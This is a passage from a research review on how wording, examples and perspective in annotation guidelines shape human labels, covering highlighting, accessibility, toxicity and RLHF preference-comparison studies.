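Swapping one vague term for another had no consistent effect. When annotators looked for "critical" words instead of words that "support" the answer, the share of words they highlighted fell from 36% to 29% in the reviews but rose from 32% to 43% in the questions. With the removal test, they highlighted 21% in the reviews and 20% in the questions, the lowest shares for any instruction. The examples also affected how much annotators highlighted. With the same written instruction, they highlighted 36% of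 words in the reviews after seeing the key-word examples and 45% after seeing the phrase examples.

Annotators who used the removal test on reviews also agreed with one another most. Adding examples to a vague instruction did not raise agreement. Most of these patterns disappeared for the commonsense questions, where agreement was generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions were shorter and common sense varies less than taste in movies.

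The choice of instruction also changed which explanation method scored highest. On the reviews, Integrated Gradient had the best agreement score of five methods, 0.47, with highlights from the removal test. With highlights from the phrase examples, it scored 0.34, behind two methods at 0.41.

Chiang and Lee's study is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. They hand-picked reliable workers on Mechanical Turk and do not describe assigning them to instructions at random. With three annotators per item, differences of a few points could come from which workers rated the items rather than from the instructions.

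### Clear rules and vague standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule. A ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because someone still has to decide what is excessive. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *The Economics of Human Oversight*, a working paper that also circulates as *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, applied the distinction to annotation. They showed 307 people 100 photos of building entrances and asked whether each was barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair. Each person got one of three instructions at random:

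- The *standard* required that wheelchair users could get in without another person's help.
- The *incomplete rules* ruled out steps, allowed a small doorstep or curb if technically necessary, and required ramps to be easy and safe to use.
- The *full rules* also ruled out steps, but set a limit of 2 centimeters for a doorstep or curb and required ramps to have a handrail.

Half of the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if 8 out of 10 randomly selected answers were correct.

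Average accuracy was 74.9% with the standard, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 85.6% with the full rules. The bonus made less difference. Accuracy was 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it, and its effect was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. People took 2.95 seconds per photo with the full rules and 2.56 with the standard.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much the rules improved accuracy. The raw gap between the full rules and the standard is 10.7 percentage points. The text reports 13 points, based on a regression that compares the same two groups while adjusting for the bonus, age, education and experience. But the regression appears to use the logarithm of accuracy, because its intercept is 4.27, which is impossible as a proportion and is the natural logarithm of about 71.5. If so, the coefficient of 0.13 means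 that accuracy was about 14% higher in relative terms, which fits the raw averages (85.6 / 74.9 ≈ 1.14). The table's caption gives a third figure, 24 points, which matches no comparison in the table and is probably an error.

The regression uses one accuracy score per person, so it avoids the clustering problem. The answer key is a bigger problem because one of the researchers labeled the photos according to the full rules, so "accuracy" means agreement with those rules. A ramp without a handrail counts as a barrier under the full rules, but an annotator who had only the standard could reasonably decide that a wheelchair user would manage.

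The results fit this concern. The incomplete rules ruled out steps but improved accuracy by only 1.9 points over the standard. Most of the gain came with the full rules, which added the handrail and the height limit. The gain was concentrated in photos of entrances with barriers, where accuracy rose from 60% with the standard to 76% with the full rules.

Laux and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules draw on German building codes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. These are good reasons for a company to adopt the rules, but they don't show that the rules made people better at recognizing which entrances a wheelchair user can get through. Researchers could test that by asking wheelchair users to try the entrances.

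### Comparing language-model responses

Few randomized experiments have varied the instructions for comparing language-model responses, even in 2025 and 2026, although RLHF depends on these comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question annotators were asked, but they weren't comparing written responses.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Contextualized Evaluations*, which studied requests that leave out something important, such as "Is coffee good for you?" from a user who may have high blood pressure. Raters chose between responses from two models in one of three settings, picked at random. In the standard setting, they saw only the request and the responses. In the second, they also saw invented follow-up questions and answers about the user, which the models hadn't seen. In the third, both the models and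 the raters saw this context. The researchers collected 2,700 ratings, three for each pair of responses in each setting.

Context raised agreement between human raters by about 3 to 5 points. Across all the experiments, which also used AI judges, context sometimes reversed which model ranked higher.

The cleanest comparison is between the standard setting and the one in which only the raters had context, because the models generated responses under the same conditions in both. But raters with context also had to check both responses against each detail about the user before choosing, so their procedure changed along with their information. They also answered a narrower question. Raters may agree more about which response is better for someone with high blood pressure than for an unknown user, even if their judgments are no more accurate.

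*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring by detailed criteria with choosing by plain preference. Fifty-one lawyers each assessed AI-written legal work on up to 30 tasks. For some tasks, they scored three outputs using a rubric of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. For others, they picked the better output in each pair. Each lawyer started with a randomly chosen method and then alternated. The researchers had prompted the AI model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, so they could check the lawyers' judgments against the intended order.

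Plain preferences matched that order in 66.9% of comparisons and rubric scores in 54.2%, where chance would give 50%. Preferences also took less than half as long as rubric scores. In this case, more detailed instructions moved judgments further from the researchers' answer key.

Length may explain much of the result, because the better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker outputs to reverse which output in the pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about two thirds of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for every pair, preferences would match the intended order only about 56% of the time without the part associated with length, close to the figure for rubrics. But longer legal work can be better, since careful analysis takes space. The rubrics may also have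 rewarded different qualities from those in the prompts, and the answer format changed along with the instructions.

There are few experiments on rating questions, and cost hardly explains why. Ghafouri and colleagues propose writing two equivalent versions of 10% to 15% of items and showing each annotator only one version of each. This requires no extra labels because nobody answers the same item twice. They estimate that writing 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work.

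### Accuracy or only uniformity?

The larger effects tend to come from instructions that give annotators new information. Rearranging screens moved the share of tweets with a given label by about 7 points. The removal test reduced highlighting by 15 points in the reviews and 12 in the questions, compared with asking for words that "support" the answer. The full accessibility rules raised agreement with the answer key by 11 points, and detailed hate speech criteria raised agreement between annotators by about 20 points in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. This pattern is only suggestive, because the figures measure different things and the items weren't comparable. Röttger and colleagues used contested posts, while Laux and colleagues picked photos in which the features of the entrance were clearly visible.

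It is also easier to show that labels became more uniform than that they became more accurate. The tasks of labeling hate speech and important words have no independent answer key, and the key for the entrances task came from one of the instructions being tested. Detailed instructions can improve accuracy if they tell annotators something true that they didn't know, but these experiments can't show whether that happened.

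Researchers don't always want annotators to agree. In the study by Munir and colleagues, annotators who had talked about their own experience agreed less (alpha = 0.066) than the others (alpha = 0.111), and the researchers regard the lower agreement as a success.

An independent answer key is easier to obtain in fields with recognized experts, such as medicine and law. Researchers have tested picture examples in medical labeling and detailed guidelines in legal search.

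## Examples in annotation guidelines

Annotation guidelines often illustrate a definition with a few correctly labeled examples. These can settle cases that the definition leaves open. An annotator asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may not know whether to count a wolf, a cartoon or a stuffed toy, and a labeled picture of a stuffed toy would settle the last case. But annotators can also draw conclusions from an example that the requester didn't intend. They may treat it as typical and look for similar items, or assume that anything milder than the mildest "harmful" example isn't harmful.

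### Settling borderline cases

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested what crowdworkers do when a short question leaves the requester's intention unclear. In one task, the requester wanted "dog" to include wolves and foxes but not cartoons, toys, robots or statues. Workers who saw no examples labeled 70% of the pictures as the requester intended, compared with 66% for workers who saw randomly chosen examples and 90% for those who saw examples that other workers had found ambiguous.

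Workers also applied the examples to cases they hadn't seen. After learning that a robot dog didn't count, they correctly rejected every stuffed toy, compared with 22% without examples. The random examples may have lowered accuracy on wolves and foxes, which fell from 37% to 15%, but these figures seem to come from about 27 judgments each, so the fall could be due to chance. "Accuracy" here also means agreement with an intention that workers could only guess at without the examples.

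### Setting a threshold by example

Annotators can infer from the mix of labels among the examples how often to expect each one. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, randomly assigned 255 crowdworkers to five versions of a task in which they judged whether a product matched an online shopping search. An iPhone case, for instance, does not match a search for "iphone". The written instructions were identical, but the share of practice items whose correct answer was "Not Matching" ranged from 8% to 84%. The share was 83% among the items used to test the workers.

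Workers in the group with the fewest "Not Matching" practice items caught 70% of the products that didn't match, compared with 83% in the group with the most. When workers did choose "Not Matching", they were right about nine times in ten in every group. Together, these figures imply that workers applied the label to roughly 64% of products in the first group and 75% in the last. Their threshold for calling something a mismatch had moved, although the definition had not. (Documents that an assessor has already judged can move the threshold in a similar way.)

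Practice items probably have a stronger effect than examples in a guideline. Workers had to complete 20 practice items, received an explanation of each mistake, and lost access to the task if they made too many mistakes. Only 116 of the 255 workers passed, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Patterns that item writers copy

Annotators who write new items can copy patterns from the instruction examples, making those patterns over-represented in the dataset. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this *instruction bias* in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks, which are sets of questions for testing AI models. For each one, they searched the examples shown to crowdworkers for repeated sequences of at least two words, merged similar sequences and kept the most frequent. They then looked for the same pattern in the finished dataset.

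| Dataset | Pattern | Instruction examples with it | Test items with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration of events) | "How long did", "How long was" and similar | 3 of 3 | 87.6% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | "How many" yards, points, years, field goals or touchdowns | 7 of 10 | 62.5% |
| Quoref (working out who or what a word refers to) | "What is the name" and similar | 4 of 11 | 60% |
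| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | "What is", "What did" and similar | 1 of 7 | 41.5% |

On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of instruction examples and 62% of test items. These averages count MC-TACO five times, once for each of its question types. Counting it once lowers them to about 65% and 56%.

Finding the same pattern in the guideline examples and the data doesn't prove that annotators copied it. Many English questions begin with "What is" or "What did", and in MultiRC that opening was much more common in the data than in the examples. People reading about football also naturally ask about touchdowns. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each dataset's patterns tend to match its own instructions.

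Their better evidence is an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks. In the duration task, 68% of questions followed the "how long" pattern when the students saw examples, and 38% did when they didn't. In the Quoref task, 32% of questions used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The sample is small and the paper doesn't explain how students were assigned to the two versions, but the difference is large in both tasks. The duration result without examples also suggests that more than a third of those questions would have used "how long" anyway.

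The team then trained models on seven of the datasets, once with only the items that had the pattern and once with all items. The table shows F1 scores for three of these datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The model was NumNet+ for DROP and the smaller of two T5 models for the others.

| Dataset | Trained on pattern items: test items with / without the pattern | Trained on all items: test items with / without the pattern |
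|---|---|---|
| DROP | 75.7 / 31.8 | 76.0 / 78.9 |
| Quoref | 85.9 / 66.0 | 86.7 / 73.1 |
| SciQA | 80.7 / 79.7 | 80.6 / 80.2 |

A model trained only on DROP's "how many yards" questions did badly on the others, but the gap disappeared once training included them. The pattern in DROP largely separates one kind of question from another, so the initial gap mostly shows that models need training on both kinds. In Quoref, a model trained on all the questions still scored 13.6 points higher on those with the pattern than on those without it. This gap inflates the benchmark's overall score if the pattern is more common than it should be. With the pattern in 60% of test items, the overall score is about 81. It would be about 74 if the pattern appeared in only 8%, as in the questions that students wrote without examples, and the model's score on each kind of question stayed the same.

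Larger models were not consistently less affected. On the six datasets tested with both sizes of T5, the average gap after full training was 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. For BART, another language model, it was 4.9 points at both sizes. All of these models are very small by current standards.

Workers in these projects were writing questions. A rater who chooses between two finished responses has no opening phrase to copy, so the figures are weak evidence about preference labels. Examples could still narrow a rater's idea of what belongs in a category, but evidence for that has to come from people who label existing items. In one such case, annotators highlighted more text after seeing longer sample highlights.

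### Pictures of surgical instruments

A much larger study of labeling comes from medicine. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk outline the instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Each person worked from one of three guidelines:

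- *Minimal text* described common cases in 168 words.
- *Extended text* used 446 words and added uncommon cases and written counterexamples.
- *Extended text with pictures* used 961 words and added annotated images, including images of rare cases.

The researchers compared the outlines with high-quality reference labels and counted severe errors, such as missing an instrument altogether. Extending the text didn't help, as the number of severe errors changed by between −32% and +15% depending on the provider, with a median of +0.4%, relative to minimal text. Adding pictures to the extended text reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% among crowdworkers and by a median of 34% at the four companies. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures didn't make their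 outlines significantly more accurate.

Professional annotators had expected both pictures and detailed text to help, according to a survey of 298 of them, so they were half right.

Every provider received the three versions in the same order, starting with minimal text and ending with pictures. The versions were at least ten days apart so that details from the fuller guidelines couldn't reach people working from the shorter ones. Different annotators worked on each version. A company might still have become better at the task over time, although the lack of improvement with the second version makes this explanation less likely. It's harder to tell how much the pictures themselves contributed, because the third guideline also had twice as many words as the second and covered more cases. An annotation company paid for part of the work and had employed the lead researcher.

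*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found that better instructions improved labels far more than the companies' own quality checks did. When checkers had the fuller guidelines, their checks raised the median overlap with the reference outlines by less than 2%. The follow-up used the same three guidelines and the same number of crowdworkers as the first study, so it's probably not an independent replication.

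### Three profane examples

The word "harmful" has no clear boundary, so the examples in a guideline can affect how raters interpret it. A guideline might define a harmful response as one that could cause injury or serious distress, then give three examples that all happen to contain profanity. Suppose raters then compare two answers to a person with diabetes, one that politely explains that skipping insulin for a week is fine and one that gives correct advice but swears. The examples could lead them to label the second answer harmful, even though the first fits the definition.

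Raters who follow the definition will call the polite answer more harmful, but those who go by resemblance to the examples may pick the one that swears. If raters also have to rate severity, some may notice the danger but rate it as mild because nothing like it appears in the guideline. If most raters go by resemblance, the labels will measure rudeness, even if the raters agree with each other.

Research on how people learn words suggests why three similar examples are riskier than one. In experiments reviewed in *Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025), people who saw one dalmatian called a "fep" usually took the word to mean dogs in general. Those who saw several dalmatians were more likely to take it to mean dalmatians. Seeing only dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every dog.

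The same reasoning applies to the profane examples. Suppose a fifth of harmful responses contain profanity. If the requester picked three at random, the chance that all of them would be profane is 0.2³, or 0.008. If "harmful" meant only profane responses, it would be certain. A rater who began with 1% confidence in the narrow meaning should then be about 56% confident in it:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008) ≈ 0.56

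After one profane example, the figure would be only about 5%. This calculation exaggerates the danger for real raters, who already know the word "harmful" and may realize that guideline writers choose vivid examples. Caplan also argues that people don't necessarily learn by such calculations, since their conclusions depend partly on whether they see the items together or one at a time.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much examples change the answers of people who already understand a term. Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media. For a random half, the question added "like Facebook and Twitter". Of those given the examples, 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7% of the others. Most of the difference came from Slovenia. Nearly eight in ten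 people thought of Facebook whether or not the question named it, which may be why the shift was small.

### Choosing better examples

The simplest remedy is to leave examples out. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a dataset of explanations, showed annotators sample questions with correct answers but no sample explanations, to avoid suggesting what a good explanation looks like. It didn't test whether this made a difference. Omitting examples is sensible when annotators write text and variety matters, but it may do more harm than good when they assign labels. Across the six tasks that Pradhan and colleagues tried, average accuracy was 72% without examples and 78% with random ones.

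Examples near the boundary worked better, averaging 86%. A short description of the ambiguous concept and its label, with no picture, did slightly better, at 89%. For the harm guideline, this suggests adding the polite advice about insulin, along with a note that dangerous advice counts as harmful however politely it is worded. A fourth profane example would add little. Similarly, *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* found that unusual examples of food changed people's reports of what they ate more than typical ones did, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway.

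The guideline could also include a counterexample, such as a harmless answer that contains profanity. This would show annotators that profanity alone doesn't make an answer harmful, but the evidence for counterexamples is mixed. The boundary examples in the dog tasks included both things to select and things to reject, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the surgical study, the longer text that included written counterexamples brought no improvement.

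When annotators write text, examples that encourage variety can also make the results less accurate. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers reworded sentences after seeing two sample rewordings. When both samples only swapped words, 90% of the workers' rewordings kept the original meaning. When both also changed the sentence structure, the rewordings were more diverse, but only 74% kept the meaning. With one sample of each kind, 89% kept the meaning, but the rewordings were little more diverse than with word swaps alone. How far the samples departed from the original mattered more than how much they differed from each other.

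Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of examples, but they didn't test this. Adding more examples may not be enough, since the five datasets in which the pattern was more common in the data than in the instructions had 7 to 18 examples each. The closest test of rotation is another condition in the rewording experiment, in which workers received an earlier worker's version instead of the original sentence. Diversity rose, but 68% of the rewordings kept the original meaning, compared with 74% when everyone started from the original.

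For preference labels, rotating examples would spread the influence of any one example across raters rather than remove it, and might lower agreement if raters form different ideas of the threshold. But if the requester records which examples each rater saw, they can measure the examples' effect. All the examples in the pool could still share a flaw, such as profanity, that nobody has noticed. Balancing the labels among the examples also helps. In the shopping task, majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when "Matching" and "Not Matching" were about equally common among the practice items, compared with 85% when the practice items resembled the real mix.

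Requesters don't have to think of all the difficult cases themselves. Pradhan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to search the internet for pictures that would be hard to label under the dog question. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 of 15 submissions were plausible, compared with 9 of 15 when they worked alone. One worker sent in a Chihuahua labeled "toy dog". The researchers had been thinking of children's toys, and learned that the phrase also refers to small breeds.

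## Whose offense the question asks about

Examples can narrow what annotators count as offensive, but they don't specify whose reaction matters. Suppose 30 of every 100 people would find a joke offensive, and annotators know this. If asked whether the joke offends them personally, 30 of 100 annotators should say yes. If asked whether it would offend anyone, all 100 should say yes, and if asked whether it would offend most people, all 100 should say no. All of these answers are correct because the three questions measure different constructs.

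### Questions from real datasets

Researchers have written toxicity questions from several perspectives:

- *The annotator.* Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" The answer describes the annotator's own reaction, which nobody else is in a position to correct.
- *Anyone.* Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked how much a post could be seen as offensive "to anyone". This measures the reaction of the most easily offended reader the annotator thinks worth considering.
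- *Other people in general.* Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked about AI-generated images, "How harmful would others find this?" This is close to asking about most people, though "others" leaves open how many.
- *The group mentioned.* When Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues were choosing posts, three research assistants checked whether each one was "offensive to minorities". Annotators outside the group have to guess.
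- *People in the discussion.* For Perspective, its toxicity detector, Google's Jigsaw unit defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that would probably drive people out of a conversation. That is a prediction about behavior, and an insult can also keep an argument going.
- *The platform.* Kumar and colleagues also asked "Should this comment be allowed online?" This asks what the rule should be. Asking whether a comment breaks an existing rule is different again, because an annotator can apply a rule they disagree with.

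Some questions don't specify whose perspective to take. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) asked two annotators "Is the tweet toxic or offensive?" to get their subjective opinions, but the question could also be read as asking about the public's view or Twitter's rules. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked "How offensive do you think it is?", which is only slightly clearer, because a person who doesn't mind swearing may still consider a swear word offensive.

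The adjective also matters. In a pilot survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About 10% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, compared with 3% for "offensive" and none for "hateful". Comparing "toxic to you" labels with "offensive to anyone" labels would therefore mix the effect of the adjective with the effect of whose reaction the question asks about.

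### To you and to anyone

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be seen as offensive to anyone. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, averaged 0.33 on the personal question and 0.55 on the question about anyone. Workers answered "yes" to the personal question 26.9% of the time and to the question about anyone 42.5% of the time.

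This gap is twice as large as any effect the experiment was designed to test. When the researchers encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race, the average for "anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Pointing out the dialect had the same effect on that question but didn't significantly change what workers themselves found offensive.

Workers evidently didn't take "anyone" literally, since almost any tweet will offend somebody and they still answered no about a third of the time. They probably had some reasonable reader in mind, but the question didn't specify which reader.

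In their later work, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked both questions on graded scales. The answers correlated at 0.86 overall, 0.77 for posts in African American English, 0.75 for anti-Black posts and 0.70 for vulgar ones. They averaged the two answers into a single offensiveness score and did not report separate averages.

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within any one category, probably because annotators found the anti-Black posts far more offensive than the rest. The answers to both questions separate those posts from the others, which raises the overall correlation without showing that the answers agree on harder cases. Within the vulgar posts, the correlation is 0.70, so the answers to one question account for only about half of the variation in the answers to the other (0.70² = 0.49).

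Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the questions interchangeable. If three posts get ratings of 1, 2 and 3 on one question and 2, 3 and 4 on the other, the correlation is 1, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation. But if a company removes every post rated 3 or higher, it will remove one post under the first question and two under the second.

The shift may vary from post to post, in which case it can change how posts compare with each other, as a constant shift would not. One of the vulgar posts in the study was a complaint about mosquito bites. An annotator who doesn't mind swearing might rate it 1 for themselves and 4 for anyone, then rate a mild insult 2 for themselves and 3 for anyone. The two questions would rank these posts in opposite orders, and averaging the two ratings would give both posts 2.5.

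The shift also varies between groups of annotators. Wang and colleagues had 637 people rate images for harm to themselves and to others, on a scale from 0 to 4. White annotators' ratings averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators' ratings averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Asking about others cut the difference between the two groups from 0.39 to 0.19. The gap between ratings for self and others was also smaller for women than for men, even when the researchers left out sexual and gender-related images.

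Annotators tend to agree more when rating how a text would affect other people than when rating how it affects themselves, as one would expect if they are all estimating the same thing. In the 2019 experiment, kappa was 0.48 for "anyone" and 0.30 for "you". Wang and colleagues write that the personal ratings were more consistent, but their agreement scores were lower for harm to self (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66).

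In all three studies, each annotator answered both questions. Seeing both may make annotators think the answers should differ, or make them try to look consistent, so the gap could be larger or smaller than it would be between separate groups. Randomly assigning each annotator to one perspective would avoid this problem, but such experiments are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closest, but its groups had different instructions as well as different questions.

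*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) varied the definition instead of the perspective. The study recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, gave half of them a definition of "extremely offensive" language and let the rest use their own. Differences between world regions were smaller among people given the definition, but still significant. The definition covered only the top of the five-point scale, which may have limited its effect.

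### Toxic but allowed

People often find a comment toxic without wanting it removed. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For each comment, participants said how toxic they personally found it, whether they would want to see that type of comment, and whether it should be allowed online.

Participants didn't want to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. Of all the comments they didn't want to see, they thought 70% should be removed. If that rate holds for the comments they rated toxic, they objected to seeing a comment and also thought it should be removed in only about 26% of those cases (0.37 × 0.70). Three in ten participants never chose removal, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

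The researchers conclude that people don't distinguish strongly between filtering a comment for themselves and removing it for everyone. The drop is bigger between calling a comment toxic and not wanting to see it. Some of that drop may reflect uncertainty rather than tolerance, because participants could answer "It depends on the context".

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, found a similar gap for YouTube comments on political news. On general topics, Democrats and Republicans each thought that 23% of the comments their own group had marked as offensive should not be allowed on social media. For Independents, the figure was 17%. A platform that removed every comment a group called offensive would take down four to six times as many as that group wanted removed.

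### Predicting other people's reactions

Questions about other people are useful only if annotators can predict how those people will react. Weerasooriya and colleagues tested whether they can, using 2,310 comments from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. They aimed for at least six annotators from each political group per comment. Annotators rated how offensive they found the comment, then predicted how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it.

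The table shows kappa between one group's predictions and the other group's actual reactions. For general comments, it also shows kappa between the two groups' own reactions, which is the score the predictors would have gotten by assuming the other group felt as they did.

| Who predicted whom | General: predictions | General: own reactions | Abortion: predictions | Guns: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
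| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

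Trying to take the other group's perspective barely helped. Annotators' predictions beat their own reactions by at most 0.04 and did worse in two cases.

The predictors also agreed with one another more than with the people they were predicting. On general comments, kappa between Democrats' and Independents' predictions about Republicans was 0.49, but kappa between either group's predictions and what Republicans actually said was at most 0.37. On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but both groups predicted Democrats' answers no better than chance. A team of these annotators would have produced consistent labels that reflected a shared stereotype.

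The results for abortion and guns may understate how well people predict. On guns, even the Democrats' and Independents' own reactions had a kappa of −0.04, down from 0.43 on general comments. A majority among about six people can easily change with different annotators, and kappa can be low when most comments get the same label.

The direction of the errors varies by group, so a requester can't correct them by subtracting a constant. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside each group rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. The researchers suggest that greater awareness of some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

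Asking about a group also means assuming that its members react alike. Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Even a perfect prediction of a country's average would be a poor guide to any one person's rating.

### Real disagreement or a shared policy

Personal questions can reveal differences in how people react that a question about others can hide. Pei and Jurgens had 262 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race, rate Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, after adjusting for age, gender and education. The comments' original offensiveness scores correlated at 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings, but only at about 0.4 with those of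 Black or Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens warn that models trained on labels from White annotators may underestimate how offensive other people find a comment. Part of the difference in correlations could be noise, though, because each comment got only about nine ratings, usually with just one or two from Black or Asian annotators.

Developers can also use personal answers to adjust a filter for each user. Kumar and colleagues found that choosing a separate cut-off on Perspective's score for each participant improved accuracy by 86% on average, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by 22%.

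But a platform with one policy has to make a single decision about each comment, and that decision shouldn't depend on how easily the annotator is offended. Annotators who are asked about others are meant to set their own tolerance aside, and the higher agreement suggests that they partly do, unless they only share a stereotype, as in the predictions about Republicans and Democrats. However, someone still has to decide how many people, or which people, must be offended before a comment is removed. Detailed written criteria can settle that, so annotators don't have to guess at anyone's feelings.

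If the policy depends on a group's reaction, requesters can avoid guesswork by asking members of that group whether the comment offends them personally. With enough annotators, requesters can work out from these answers whether a comment offends anyone, most people or a particular group. They can't recover personal reactions from answers to "Is this offensive to anyone?" However, the personal question requires many more annotators. If a comment offends 10% of people, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen annotators finds it offensive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It takes 22 annotators to raise that chance to 90%.

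## "More helpful" and "less harmful" in guidelines for comparing responses

Someone who writes a question comparing two AI responses has to choose which property counts, just as someone who writes a question about offense has to choose whose reaction counts. The choice of property often decides the label when one response is both more useful and riskier than the other.

### One request, four questions

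Suppose a user writes, "I've locked myself out of my apartment. How do I pick the lock?" Response A explains how to do it with two paper clips. Response B says, "I can't help you break into a home. If you really live there, call a locksmith."

| Question | Likely pick | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | A | It gives the user what they asked for |
| Which response is less harmful? | B | A burglar could use the instructions in A |
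| Which response is better overall? | Either | It depends on how much the rater cares about each property |
| Which response better follows the rule against making assumptions about the user? | A | B hints that the user may be a burglar |

The rule in the last row comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The result could be different under OpenAI's InstructGPT guideline that harmless outputs don't promote illegal activity. A rater may decide that neither response breaks that rule if they believe the user, but one who suspects a burglary will pick B.

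The overall question can divide raters who agree about everything else. Suppose two raters both score A 4 points higher than B for helpfulness and 3 points higher for harm. If a rater gives helpfulness a weight of w and harm a weight of 1 − w, they will pick A when

4w > 3(1 − w), or w > 3/7 ≈ 0.43

A rater with a weight of 0.5 picks A, and one with a weight of 0.4 picks B. The dataset records this as a disagreement about the responses, although the raters disagree only about priorities. A reward model trained on many such labels will learn the average priorities of whoever did the rating.

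### Anthropic's two tasks

Anthropic collected its 2022 preference labels through two tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team didn't aim to define "helpful" or "harmful" and mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions. The researchers hoped that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

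Longer instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to mark down needless questions, invented statistics and claims to have a family or a pet. They also said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. "Helpful" therefore included some harmlessness, and a worker who followed the instructions would choose a polite refusal over a good plan for a robbery.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that red-teaming workers had to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Both a rude reply and a dangerous one fit that description, and workers had to decide for themselves which was more harmful. Partway through the project, Anthropic suggested that its regular workers also treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. After that, those workers may have applied "harmful" to more kinds of replies than other workers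 did.

Workers didn't always follow the guidance. The longer instructions warned them that the model made up web links, but they still often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. The thin definitions may partly explain the low agreement, but Anthropic also didn't select workers for agreement, and the researchers suspect that this sample was unrepresentative. The labels also relied mostly on the intuitions of a small group, since about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when the team reviewed its workers.

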